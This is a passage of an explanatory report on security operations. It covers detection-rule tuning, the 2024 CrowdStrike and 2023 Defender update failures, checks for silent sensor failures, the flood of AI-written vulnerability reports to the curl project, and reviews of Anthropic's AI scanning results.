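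This matters because, in the SOC data behind *Ruling the Unruly*, four of 42 incidents were detected only by rules that were at most a week old. DeepCASE sends unfamiliar events to a person, which seems safer here. By the rule of three, a SOC would need about 300 human decisions in a row without a real alert to have good evidence that fewer than 1% of a new category's alerts were real.

### Better rules before any learning

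Some of this work may be unnecessary if the rules raise fewer useless alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* describes a rule that raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrators' page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites. Most of its false positives involved servers that did not have ColdFusion. A better version raises an alert only if the server's response grants access.

The researchers recommend six principles for writing rules. A rule should look for the attack itself instead of something loosely associated with it, check whether the attack succeeded, limit repeated alerts, and make exceptions for known harmless software. To catch variants of an attack, it should also match the parts that stay the same and not require them to appear in one exact place. Rule writers have to weigh this wider coverage against the extra alerts it can cause.

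An experienced analyst then rewrote some of the SOC's noisiest rules. Over 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a 98% reduction, from roughly 6,300 a day to somewhat over 100. The percentage applies only to the rewritten rules, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were noisy.

Better rules can also help a model that sorts the alerts afterwards. Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from an educational institution. No real incident happened during the five weeks of recording, so they added traffic from ten replayed attacks, which produced 616 alerts. About one alert in 40,000 therefore belonged to an attack, a lopsided mix that researchers call label imbalance. A program that called every alert harmless would be right more than 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack.

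To reduce the imbalance, they imitated the usual practice of switching off noisy rules. This removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts before DeepCASE ran. They then evaluated DeepCASE with an F1 score that weights attacks and harmless alerts equally.

| Rules | Average F1 |
|---|---:|
| No tuning | 0.50 |
| Light tuning | 0.49 |
| Medium tuning | 0.80 |
| Strongest tuning | 0.85 |

A program that called every alert harmless would also score about 0.50. Light tuning did not help, but the stronger versions helped a lot. Teuwen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the better balance of labels, though they could not fully separate its effect from that of a better balance among the types of alert. The scores don't predict performance in a real SOC, because the researchers copied some of the test attacks into the training data. They did this in every version, so the comparison between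 versions is more reliable than the scores.

### Blind spots and reruns of old attacks

A rule that is switched off cannot raise an alert about a real attack. The strongest tuning in the DeepCASE experiment switched off rules on every machine, including rules that had been noisy on only a few. An attack that would have set off only those rules would be missing from the data, so it could not have lowered DeepCASE's score.

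SOCs may not notice such losses. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) asked 17 professionals who write or manage detection rules about their work. The professionals judged rules mostly by the number of alerts and false positives, and the researchers found "barely any feedback loop" for missed attacks.

A SOC that discards old rules could miss real incidents. Ten of the 42 incidents in *Ruling the Unruly* were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of these rules dated from 2014 and looked for Zeus, an old family of malware that generates random-looking domain names to reach its operators. The rule caught a different kind of malware that used a similar trick, and it had produced hardly any unnecessary alerts.

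The remedy is to rerun known attacks after every change to a rule or model, which software developers call a regression test. *Ruling the Unruly* did this with a public collection of recorded attacks. The old rules raised 669 alerts on the recordings, while the new rules raised 52 and still detected every type of successful attack. The new rules no longer raised alerts for a series of failed password guesses or for scans that found nothing.

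That loss was intentional, because the SOC reports only successful attacks to its customers. Another team might want to keep alerts about failed attempts, which can be an early warning, as the first scans at the Illinois centre were. A team therefore has to decide before the test which alerts it is willing to lose, or it may treat every missing alert as an improvement.

A SOC can build its own test collection from past incidents and simulated attacks, and add each attack it later finds it missed. For a system like AACT, the test also has to include the recent history of analysts' decisions. The same recorded attack could score high in a quiet week and low after a month of harmless scans, so the team should replay it under both conditions.

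Even a large collection contains only known attacks. A team that tested the 2014 rule only against Zeus might have decided the rule was safe to delete once Zeus disappeared. It is usually better to leave an old rule running if it causes almost no work.

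## The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024: when the security tool itself malfunctions

Replaying known attacks shows whether a new rule still catches them, but a new rule can also break the program that runs it. CrowdStrike, one of the vendors in the MITRE evaluations, sells EDR software called Falcon, which puts a program called a sensor on each computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent new detection rules to Windows computers, which began to crash. It withdrew the rules 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

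The percentage is small, but many of those machines belonged to organisations that run essential services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 others, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres were disrupted. The insurer Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion, according to *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a September 2024 hearing.

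Faulty software content caused the failure, not a wrong judgement by a machine-learning model. Falcon contains such models, but CrowdStrike updates them only with a new version of the sensor. The file behind the crash held matching rules that engineers had written. The committee's chairman asked in writing how much the company relied on AI or automation to update its products, and CrowdStrike answered only that AI had not caused the incident. The company avoided the question, but the technical evidence supports its claim.

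### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The sensor's code includes templates, each like a blank form for describing one kind of behaviour. To write a rule, an engineer fills in a template's fields with the text to look for. CrowdStrike bundles the rules into a "channel file" and sends it to the sensors, where a component called the Content Interpreter compares the rules with activity on the computer. New rules can therefore reach customers without new program code.

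In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a way for programs on the same computer to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value.

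One of the two rules released on 19 July required specific text in that field. The interpreter looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list and tried to use invalid memory. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer rather than just one program. A check that the 21st value existed would have prevented the crash.

The company's simpler explanations leave out part of this. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, compared the update to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board. Both explanations make the new rule sound like the mistake, but the rule followed the company's own definition. The mistake was in the sensor and had been on customers' computers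 for nearly five months.

### Why every check passed the update

The developers had run 12 automated test cases on the template, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any value, so it could not reveal the problem either. CrowdStrike then released four rules based on the template between 5 March and 24 April, and they worked because they also used the wildcard.

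Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checks new rules against the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the validator accepted a rule that used all 21 without detecting that both relied on the same wrong assumption. Staff released the rule because they trusted the validator, the March test and the earlier releases.

Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that everyone had followed the normal process. A second reviewer would probably not have helped, because they would have seen a properly written rule that had passed its checks. Loading the file onto one Windows computer with the current sensor would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

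The company's good record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to Meyers, CrowdStrike had released 10 to 12 content updates a day, had used the validator for over a decade, and had not seen this problem before. By the rule of three, ten years without a crash is compatible with an underlying rate of three crashes in ten years. CrowdStrike also had no record for the condition that triggered this failure, a specific requirement in the 21st field.

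### Why it reached everyone and needed repair by hand

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not treat rule files as code, and sent them to all customers in one session. A customer who kept an older sensor still received the faulty file if that sensor was version 7.11 or later. Microsoft's certification of the sensor did not prevent the failure, because the tests used the rule files that existed at the time of certification.

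Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The sensor loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that also loads early. With the faulty file still on its disk, a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. GeekWire reported that somebody had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential components, and delete the file. CrowdStrike later provided a USB stick that removed the file and, on 22 July, an automated method. A congressman from Mississippi said that people in rural areas could have waited days for a technician.

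CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to over 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that had recovered. If half of all sensors had gone down, 97% online would mean that 6% of the crashed computers were still down. The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so after 29 July the count could no longer show whether some computers still needed repair.

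### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike promised a change for each weakness it had found.

| Weakness | Promised change | Date in the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the numbers of fields and values when building the sensor | An automatic comparison during the build | In use from 27 July 2024 |
| The interpreter could read past the end of the list | A check in the interpreter, and a sensor that supplies all 21 values | Due by 9 August for existing sensors |
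| Tests used wildcards | Tests that require specific text in every field | Complete for existing templates by 6 August |
| The validator relied on the definition | A check against the values that the sensor really supplies | Due by 19 August |
| New rules did not each get a full test | A test of every new rule before release | In use by 6 August |
| All customers received rules at once | Release in stages, with customer control | In use by 6 August |

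The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality process.

In a staged release, a vendor sends an update to a small group of computers first, waits, and checks for crashes or a jump in false positives before sending it to a larger group. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to only 1% of the 8.5 million computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike now updates its own computers first, so a fault this severe should not reach customers. Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, a first group of 100 has only a 10% chance of including a crash, while a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

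The vendor also has to notice the crashes. A computer that has crashed may be unable to report it, so a sensor that stops reporting after an update should count as a warning. The safeguard also requires rollback, a return to the last version that worked. The July failure showed that rollback has to work even on a computer that crashes before it can contact the vendor.

Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security vendor, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates in stages, added automatic rollback and moved code out of the kernel.

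Customers can now choose to receive new rules early, at general release, after a further delay, or not at all. Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even for an urgent threat. A computer without the latest rules may miss a new attack. An organisation can limit both this risk and the risk of a faulty update by updating some ordinary computers early and its most important servers later, provided somebody watches the early group.

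CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 customers could also set separate update schedules for groups of machines, lock them to a particular version of the rules, and see when each machine last received an update. The sensor could detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to safe mode, and outside experts were still reviewing the code. This is the company's own account, and it gives neither the reviewers' findings nor the number of customers who delay updates. Nobody seems to have published independent figures since. Staged release matters more than the optional controls because it also protects customers who never change a setting.

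Some competitors still argue that security products should do more of their work outside the kernel, where a crash would affect only one program. Meyers agreed that the damage would be smaller, but said that the kernel lets the sensor see all activity, block threats and resist attackers who try to switch it off. CrowdStrike said in 2025 that it would consider moving functions out of the kernel as Microsoft provides alternatives that protect equally well. This would make a crash less disruptive but easier to miss, since the computer would keep working without protection.

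### Updates to AI tools

CrowdStrike's distinction between code and configuration would be even riskier for an AI tool, because the tool's behaviour depends largely on learned numbers, thresholds and written instructions to a language model. As the tests of AACT showed, changing one threshold can greatly increase the share of missed alerts. A vendor that tested only new program code could release such a change without testing it.

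A format check is also a weak test of an AI update, because a new model can return correctly formatted answers and still close alerts about real attacks. Monitoring for crashes would not reveal the problem, since the computers would keep running. At each stage of the release, the vendor or the SOC should run the old and new versions on the same alerts, compare how many each one closes, and have people review a sample of the alerts they handled differently. This comparison is easier for a bad update than for drift, because an update has a known start time, while drift can build up slowly.

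### The Defender rule that deleted shortcuts

On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender did damage without crashing anything. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that the update changed the detection logic of a rule against macros (small programs inside Office documents) that call Windows functions directly. The rule began to match harmless files, and Defender deleted them. Most were the shortcuts that people click to open their programs.

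The sensor followed its rule, so each deletion was a false positive, although a faulty update caused them all. Organisations lost files only if they had set the rule to block mode. Those that had it in log-only mode, which Microsoft calls audit mode, were unaffected.

A log-only trial before turning on blocking might not have protected the others, because it tests only the version of the rule in use at the time. An organisation could have run the rule for 30 days in the autumn, found no problems, turned on blocking, and still lost its shortcuts when Microsoft changed the logic in January. When a vendor changes a rule often, a few computers need to receive each update before the rest.

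The corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts. Microsoft published a script that recreated them for many of the affected programs, and by 23 January the script had reached version 5.0. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users had trouble with Microsoft's scripts and wrote their own. Blocking or quarantining a file is much easier to reverse than deleting it, which is also relevant when an organisation decides which actions an AI agent can take without approval.

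Microsoft also published searches that listed every file the rule had acted on, so a SOC could confirm the cause and count the affected machines. The searches did not work in some cheaper editions of Defender, so customers with those editions had to run a script on each computer.

### When the tool goes quiet

People notice missing shortcuts within minutes, but when a sensor stops reporting, the alert queue looks the same as on a day without attacks. This can happen without a crash. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot attack surface reduction rules* explains that these Defender rules work only if Defender is the sole antivirus program on the computer. Someone who installs a second one for extra safety may therefore switch the rules off.

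Data can also arrive with errors. A log parser splits each log entry into fields such as time, user and address. If an update to another program changes the order of the fields, the parser may store the username as the address, and rules that search for suspicious addresses stop matching even though the number of log entries stays normal. Falcon release notes republished by Macnica (2025), a technology distributor, list two similar faults on Apple computers. The sensor had mishandled several fields in records of domain-name lookups, and one function had returned the wrong local time. The notes do not mention any missed attacks, but a rule that depended on those fields could have failed.

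The number of alerts is a poor test of whether a tool works. If a rule raises three alerts a day on average and they arrive independently, the chance of a day with none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so there would be about 18 such days a year with nothing broken. Alerts tend to come in bursts, so quiet days are probably even more common. For a rule that fires once a year, months without an alert are almost no evidence of a malfunction.

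SOCs can use three kinds of check that do not depend on waiting for an attack.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The sensor is running and can reach its server | Wrong data and broken rules |
| Harmless test file | The sensor recognises a known file and reports it | Failures in rules and models that look for other things |
| Planted test event | One complete path from log to alert works | Faults in other logs and rules |

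A heartbeat is a short message that a sensor sends at regular intervals even if nothing has happened. The SOC can count heartbeats, as CrowdStrike did after the outage, but small failures don't show up in the total. In an organisation with 10,000 computers and the same 1% variation, the count would change by about 100 in an ordinary week, so one disabled sensor would go unnoticed. The SOC therefore needs a separate warning for each server that should never be off. Laptops need more tolerance for missed heartbeats because people close them.

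The best-known harmless test file is the EICAR file, a short piece of text that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as malware. A team copies it to a computer and checks that an alert appears. Products that look mainly for suspicious behaviour may ignore the file, in which case the team needs a test from the vendor.

A planted test event checks more of the system. For example, a script could try every hour to log in with an account name that nobody uses, and a rule in the SIEM should raise an alert within ten minutes. If no alert arrives, a separate program warns the team, because a broken SIEM may be unable to report its own failure. With this schedule, the team would learn of a complete breakdown on that path within about 70 minutes.

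Software can close the expected test alerts automatically, but only if the account, machine and time all match. A broader exception could also close alerts from a real attack. The SOC should also keep the tests out of the training data for systems like AACT.

### Attack, false alarm or fault

A sudden flood or absence of alerts can have any of these causes. A team can usually separate them with a few checks:

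1. **Find out what changed.** Note which machines, rules and logs are affected and when the problem began, then compare the time with recent updates. A flood from one rule, or silence from every machine with the same sensor version, suggests a false alarm or a fault if it began just after an update.
2. **Use evidence from outside the suspect tool.** If a sensor is silent but network records show that its computer is still active, treat this as a possible attack. Meyers told the House committee that Scattered Spider, the group from MITRE's 2025 round, regularly tries to disable security tools.
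3. **Send a test event.** If it raises no alert, something on that path is broken. If it does, the path works, though other rules and logs may still have failed.
4. **In a flood, read the original records behind several alerts from different machines.** If they are harmless, set the responsible rule to log only and leave the others running. If any of them shows an attack, isolate that machine before finishing the other checks.
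5. **After a fault, go back over the gap.** Run the detection rules on any logs that the tool failed to process, and search other sources for the period when it collected nothing.

On 19 July 2024, the first two steps would have pointed to a fault. Windows computers with Falcon were crashing while Apple and Linux computers with it were not, and the crash records listed Falcon's driver, the part of the sensor that runs in the kernel. In the Defender incident, the records listed a single rule, and the deleted files were ordinary shortcuts.

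An attack can still happen during a confirmed fault. During the CrowdStrike outage, the US cybersecurity agency CISA saw criminals exploit the confusion with phishing. A SOC whose sensors were down would have found it harder to tell whether any of those attempts had succeeded.

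## Checking software flaws reported by AI

A program reading past the end of a list caused the CrowdStrike crash, and the same error is a familiar kind of security flaw. A flaw is called a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to do harm. AI tools now search code for vulnerabilities and report them in large numbers, and somebody has to check each report. For open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, the maintainers check the reports, and many of them are volunteers.

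Some of the most detailed public figures come from curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain about 30 billion copies of its code.

### False reports and the end of curl's rewards

In April 2019, the curl project began paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports, of which 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither. The bad reports did little harm because the team could usually dismiss one in a few minutes.

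That changed in late 2024, Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Curl began to receive long, well-presented reports, many of them written by language models, about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg called these reports "AI slop". Each one occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to an hour, and sometimes for three hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

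Fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from about 15%. Even if each report took only three people half an hour each, the team's work per confirmed vulnerability would have risen from about 10 hours to 30. AI may not explain the whole decline. In July 2025, Stenberg classified only about 20% of that year's submissions as AI slop, though about 95% were not vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had also misled other reporters who hid their use of it, but he couldn't prove this. Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid rewards, saw no meaningful rise in reports over the same period.

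Stenberg tried several remedies. LWN reports that he told an audience he had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

The reports then improved, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl summer of bliss* and the posts before it. By April, the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, although almost every reporter now used AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but the models also improved around that time, and curl's figures don't show how much each change contributed.

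Stenberg had never objected to AI tools themselves. Over eight to ten months, scans with three of them, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, of which probably a dozen or more were for vulnerabilities. He considers such tools much better than older code scanners. The AI tools can detect, for example, code that contradicts the comment above it or breaks the rules of an internet protocol.

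In May 2026 he received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was good at finding vulnerabilities. In November, curl received results from another Anthropic service, OSS Scanner.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| All reports, April 2019 to late 2024 (477) | 15% | 19% |
| All reports, 2025 | Under 5% | Not published |
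| All reports, 2026 | 15–16% (in April) | About 43% |
| Mythos Preview's claimed vulnerabilities, May 2026 (5) | 1 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner's claimed vulnerabilities, November 2026 (45) | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) |

The percentages are not quite comparable over time. By November, curl had raised its requirements for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, so a year earlier it would have counted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

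### From a claim to a tested repair

A careful check begins by reproducing the fault. The reporter supplies a reproducer, which is a file or short program that triggers the fault, and a tool runs it on a clean copy of the software. If the software crashes or does something else it shouldn't, the fault exists in that version with those settings. A failed attempt is less conclusive, because the tester may have used the wrong version or settings.

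Stenberg says that writing a good reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". But a reproducer only shows what the software does, and someone still has to know whether that behaviour is correct. OSS Scanner's findings came with reproducers, yet the curl team decided that three of the 45 were not bugs. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a fourth finding reported curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and that its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

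The next step is to remove duplicate reports. Comparing titles isn't enough, because one mistake in the code can cause several different crashes, and two tools may describe the same mistake in different words. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its published totals in November after discovering that many flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. A search of the project's records can also show whether someone has already fixed the flaw. The reports that remain after these checks may still be wrong.

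A second model can then look for weaknesses in the claim, such as an earlier line of code that prevents the dangerous situation. This takes little effort and can remove bad reports before they reach a person. Passing the check doesn't confirm that a report is correct, because the second model may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the first.

In the Mythos scan of curl, the same model both looked for flaws and checked them. Several helper agents read the code, and the main session compared each candidate flaw with the source again before recording it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that, after several hours' work, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

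An expert can judge how serious a reproduced flaw would be by considering whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and what harm could follow. But an outside expert may not know how people use the software. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI tool combines curl's options in ways that no real application is likely to, so the fault is real but would hurt almost nobody.

The maintainers know the software best, and they decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or intended behaviour. They can make mistakes, and an overloaded team has a reason to set a high bar. The curl project guards against both problems by letting anyone comment publicly on the assessment of a minor flaw, and by letting a reporter appeal if it refuses to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

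Finally, the maintainers check the repair. They run the reproducer again to confirm that the fault is gone, then run the project's other tests to see whether the repair broke anything else. At curl, more than 200 automatic jobs test each proposed change, so a bad patch usually wastes less human time than a bad report. Passing these tests does not show that the repair is complete. Stenberg says that researchers now use AI tools to examine every announced repair for omissions and for similar mistakes nearby.

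AI can also write patches. Some of OSS Scanner's were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix. Anthropic requires human approval before another of its products, Claude Code Security, applies any change. This seems sensible, because one AI-written patch would have made curl less safe.

### Experts' reviews of Mythos findings

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the first substantial results in May 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the model had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those.

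| Result of the review | Findings | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Valid, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less serious than the model's rating | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The sample was large, but it included only findings that the model rated as serious, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose 1,752 of the 6,202. Anthropic applied the sample's 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were truly of high or critical severity. This estimate is reasonable only if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. If the firms reviewed the clearest cases first, the estimate is too high.

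The model's severity ratings looked more accurate in a smaller review. WaveSpeedAI, a company that summarised Anthropic's documents on its blog, reports that experts contracted by Anthropic agreed exactly with the rating in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%. These cases were reports that had reached manual review, not a random sample of everything the model found. In the larger review, the experts lowered about 31% of the valid findings to below "high". With 198 cases, chance would explain a difference of only a few percentage points, so the two reviews probably covered different kinds of findings or used different standards.

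Maintainers have been stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory, so the comparison leaves out many flaws. Still, the outside firms and the maintainers both lowered a large share of the ratings.

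Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard shows that by 2 November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, valid. At curl, only 11% of OSS Scanner's claimed vulnerabilities were confirmed, but most of the difference is probably due to what was counted as valid. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. Counting curl's ordinary bugs as valid too would make 41 of its 45 findings valid, or 91%.

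Judging by the 94% figure, the tools now rarely invent a problem. Figures like curl's are more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many reports will lead to a security advisory.

The 94% figure also may not apply to many of the reports that maintainers receive. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by November and sent 3,225 of them directly, without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

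Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to being asked to trust it without details. The ledger addresses part of this objection by storing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they match what it recorded earlier, but not that the finding was right.

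Garrity doubted the high share of valid findings because he counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries in the ledger and only 202 repaired ones. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, since the edit produces a new hash, and most of the unrepaired flaws were waiting for a maintainer.

The curl scan is a poor test of Mythos overall. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, because earlier tools had led to more fixes, but those tools had already found the easier bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry attributed the result to curl's unusually strong security. By contrast, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, according to Anthropic.

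### Why a flaw is easier to check than an alert

A software flaw stays in the code until someone repairs it, so a developer can trigger it repeatedly, change one setting at a time, and ask a colleague elsewhere to do the same. A SOC analyst can't repeat a past login and has to rely on what the logs recorded. Getting more evidence may take weeks, as it did after the Postgres break-in at the Illinois centre. Staging a similar attack shows whether the tool would detect it, but not whether the original login was an attack.

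Running a working reproducer is a more independent check on the original claim than a second reviewer's opinion, because a crash does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the report. The curl team and a reporter may still disagree about severity for days, but they seldom need to argue about whether the software behaves as described.

Some flaws are harder to demonstrate than a crash, which a program can easily detect. A website that shows a document to the wrong person may appear to be working normally. The tester has to know who was allowed to see the document, just as an analyst has to know whether somebody authorised a change to a company's login system.

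Reproducing the flaws a tool reported also doesn't show what it missed. Measuring that takes a test with known answers, like MITRE's. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran such a test in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in open-source programs, and the competing systems had to find and repair them without human help. A system got credit for finding a flaw only if it supplied an input that triggered it. Because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, they could count the ones that every system missed. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, though, and nobody has a complete list of the natural flaws in a program like curl.

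### When valid reports outrun repairs

Better reports have increased curl's workload. By late May 2026, the project was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Valid reports take more work than false ones, which the team can close once somebody has refuted them. For each valid report, the team has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, prepare an advisory and discuss all of it with the reporter. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on this, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than in the first five and a half years of its reward programme.

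AI-written reports also take a long time to read. Stenberg says they run to hundreds of lines, often repeat the same points, and are just as long for a simple problem as for a complicated one. He would like submitters to begin with a short explanation in their own words.

Anthropic's figures show the same problem on a larger scale.

| Stage | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
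| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 (high or critical only) | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic added about 91 candidates a day and reported about 21. The November count includes candidates from other Claude models, which may exaggerate the growth, and many candidates may turn out to be wrong or duplicates. But by November the firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those. The company says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity.

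In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that sending out the existing backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. The pace has barely changed since, and the list has grown. Adding staff to check findings would not necessarily help, because the maintainers are short of time too. Several told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to report more slowly so they could design patches. Only about 12% of the reported flaws were known to be repaired by November. That figure is probably somewhat low, since some projects repair flaws without announcing it and others had only recently received the report.

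Waiting also carries risks. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so work was wasted. A greater danger is that an attacker with a similar model could find a flaw while the report is still in a queue. Even after a flaw is repaired, people remain exposed until they install the repair.

The maintainers of curl dealt with the pressure partly by refusing all reports throughout July 2026, except those from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts that the break restored the team's energy and that no emergency arose. In August he acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

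Ignoring the flood of reports altogether would be risky. Until this autumn, every vulnerability found in curl since October 2023 had been of low or medium severity. Then the project received a report of a serious one and brought its next release forward to 14 October to fix it, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities. Stenberg says every report in recent months involved some use of AI, so AI probably helped find this one too.

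Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and has kept only the more serious ones private. This gives attackers a little longer to exploit the minor flaws before a fix is released, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. The arrangement depends on a quick and reliable first judgement of severity. Stenberg says that over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of reports below "high". He also thinks researchers are very unlikely to understate a flaw's severity, since nearly all of them overstate it.

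Companies that scan their own code can repair flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source projects had repaired by November. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies repairing their own code rather than going through volunteer maintainers. Stenberg's preferred remedy for curl is money to pay more developers, but when the team began accepting reports only from paying customers in July, no new companies signed up.

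## What laws and official guidance require of human review

Government agencies and companies that use AI security tools may have to follow laws on human review, and several governments publish advice on when a person should review what such a tool does. Few of these rules bind users of security tools today. A 2024 American audit describes in detail how one agency supervised one tool.

### An audit of a US government tool

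The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the use of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The department's public list of AI systems for 2022 had 21 entries, two of them for cybersecurity. CISA, the part of DHS that ran both, told GAO that one of them was not AI. The office that compiled the list had included that system because it met the broad definition of AI in a presidential order, and had relied on each part of DHS to describe its own systems correctly.

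The other system, Automated PII Detection, looks for personal data (personally identifiable information, or PII) in threat reports. CISA runs a service that lets governments and companies share details of cyberattacks in real time. A report about a phishing email might include the sender's address and the name of the employee who received it, but only the address helps others block the attack. A 2015 law allows CISA to pass on personal data directly related to the threat. The tool flags possible personal data, and an analyst decides whether the flag is right and removes anything unnecessary.

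At first, staff reviewed every submission that might contain personal data. The volume became too large, so CISA changed the rules, and since 2018 analysts have reviewed only submissions in which the tool finds more than one type of personal data in the same field. For example, analysts review a field with a name and a phone number but not one with only a name. GAO does not say whether the tool removes the lone name or lets it through. According to CISA's records, changes to the screening rules reduced false positives. To learn how much personal data the rules miss, someone would have to check a sample of the fields that analysts no longer see.

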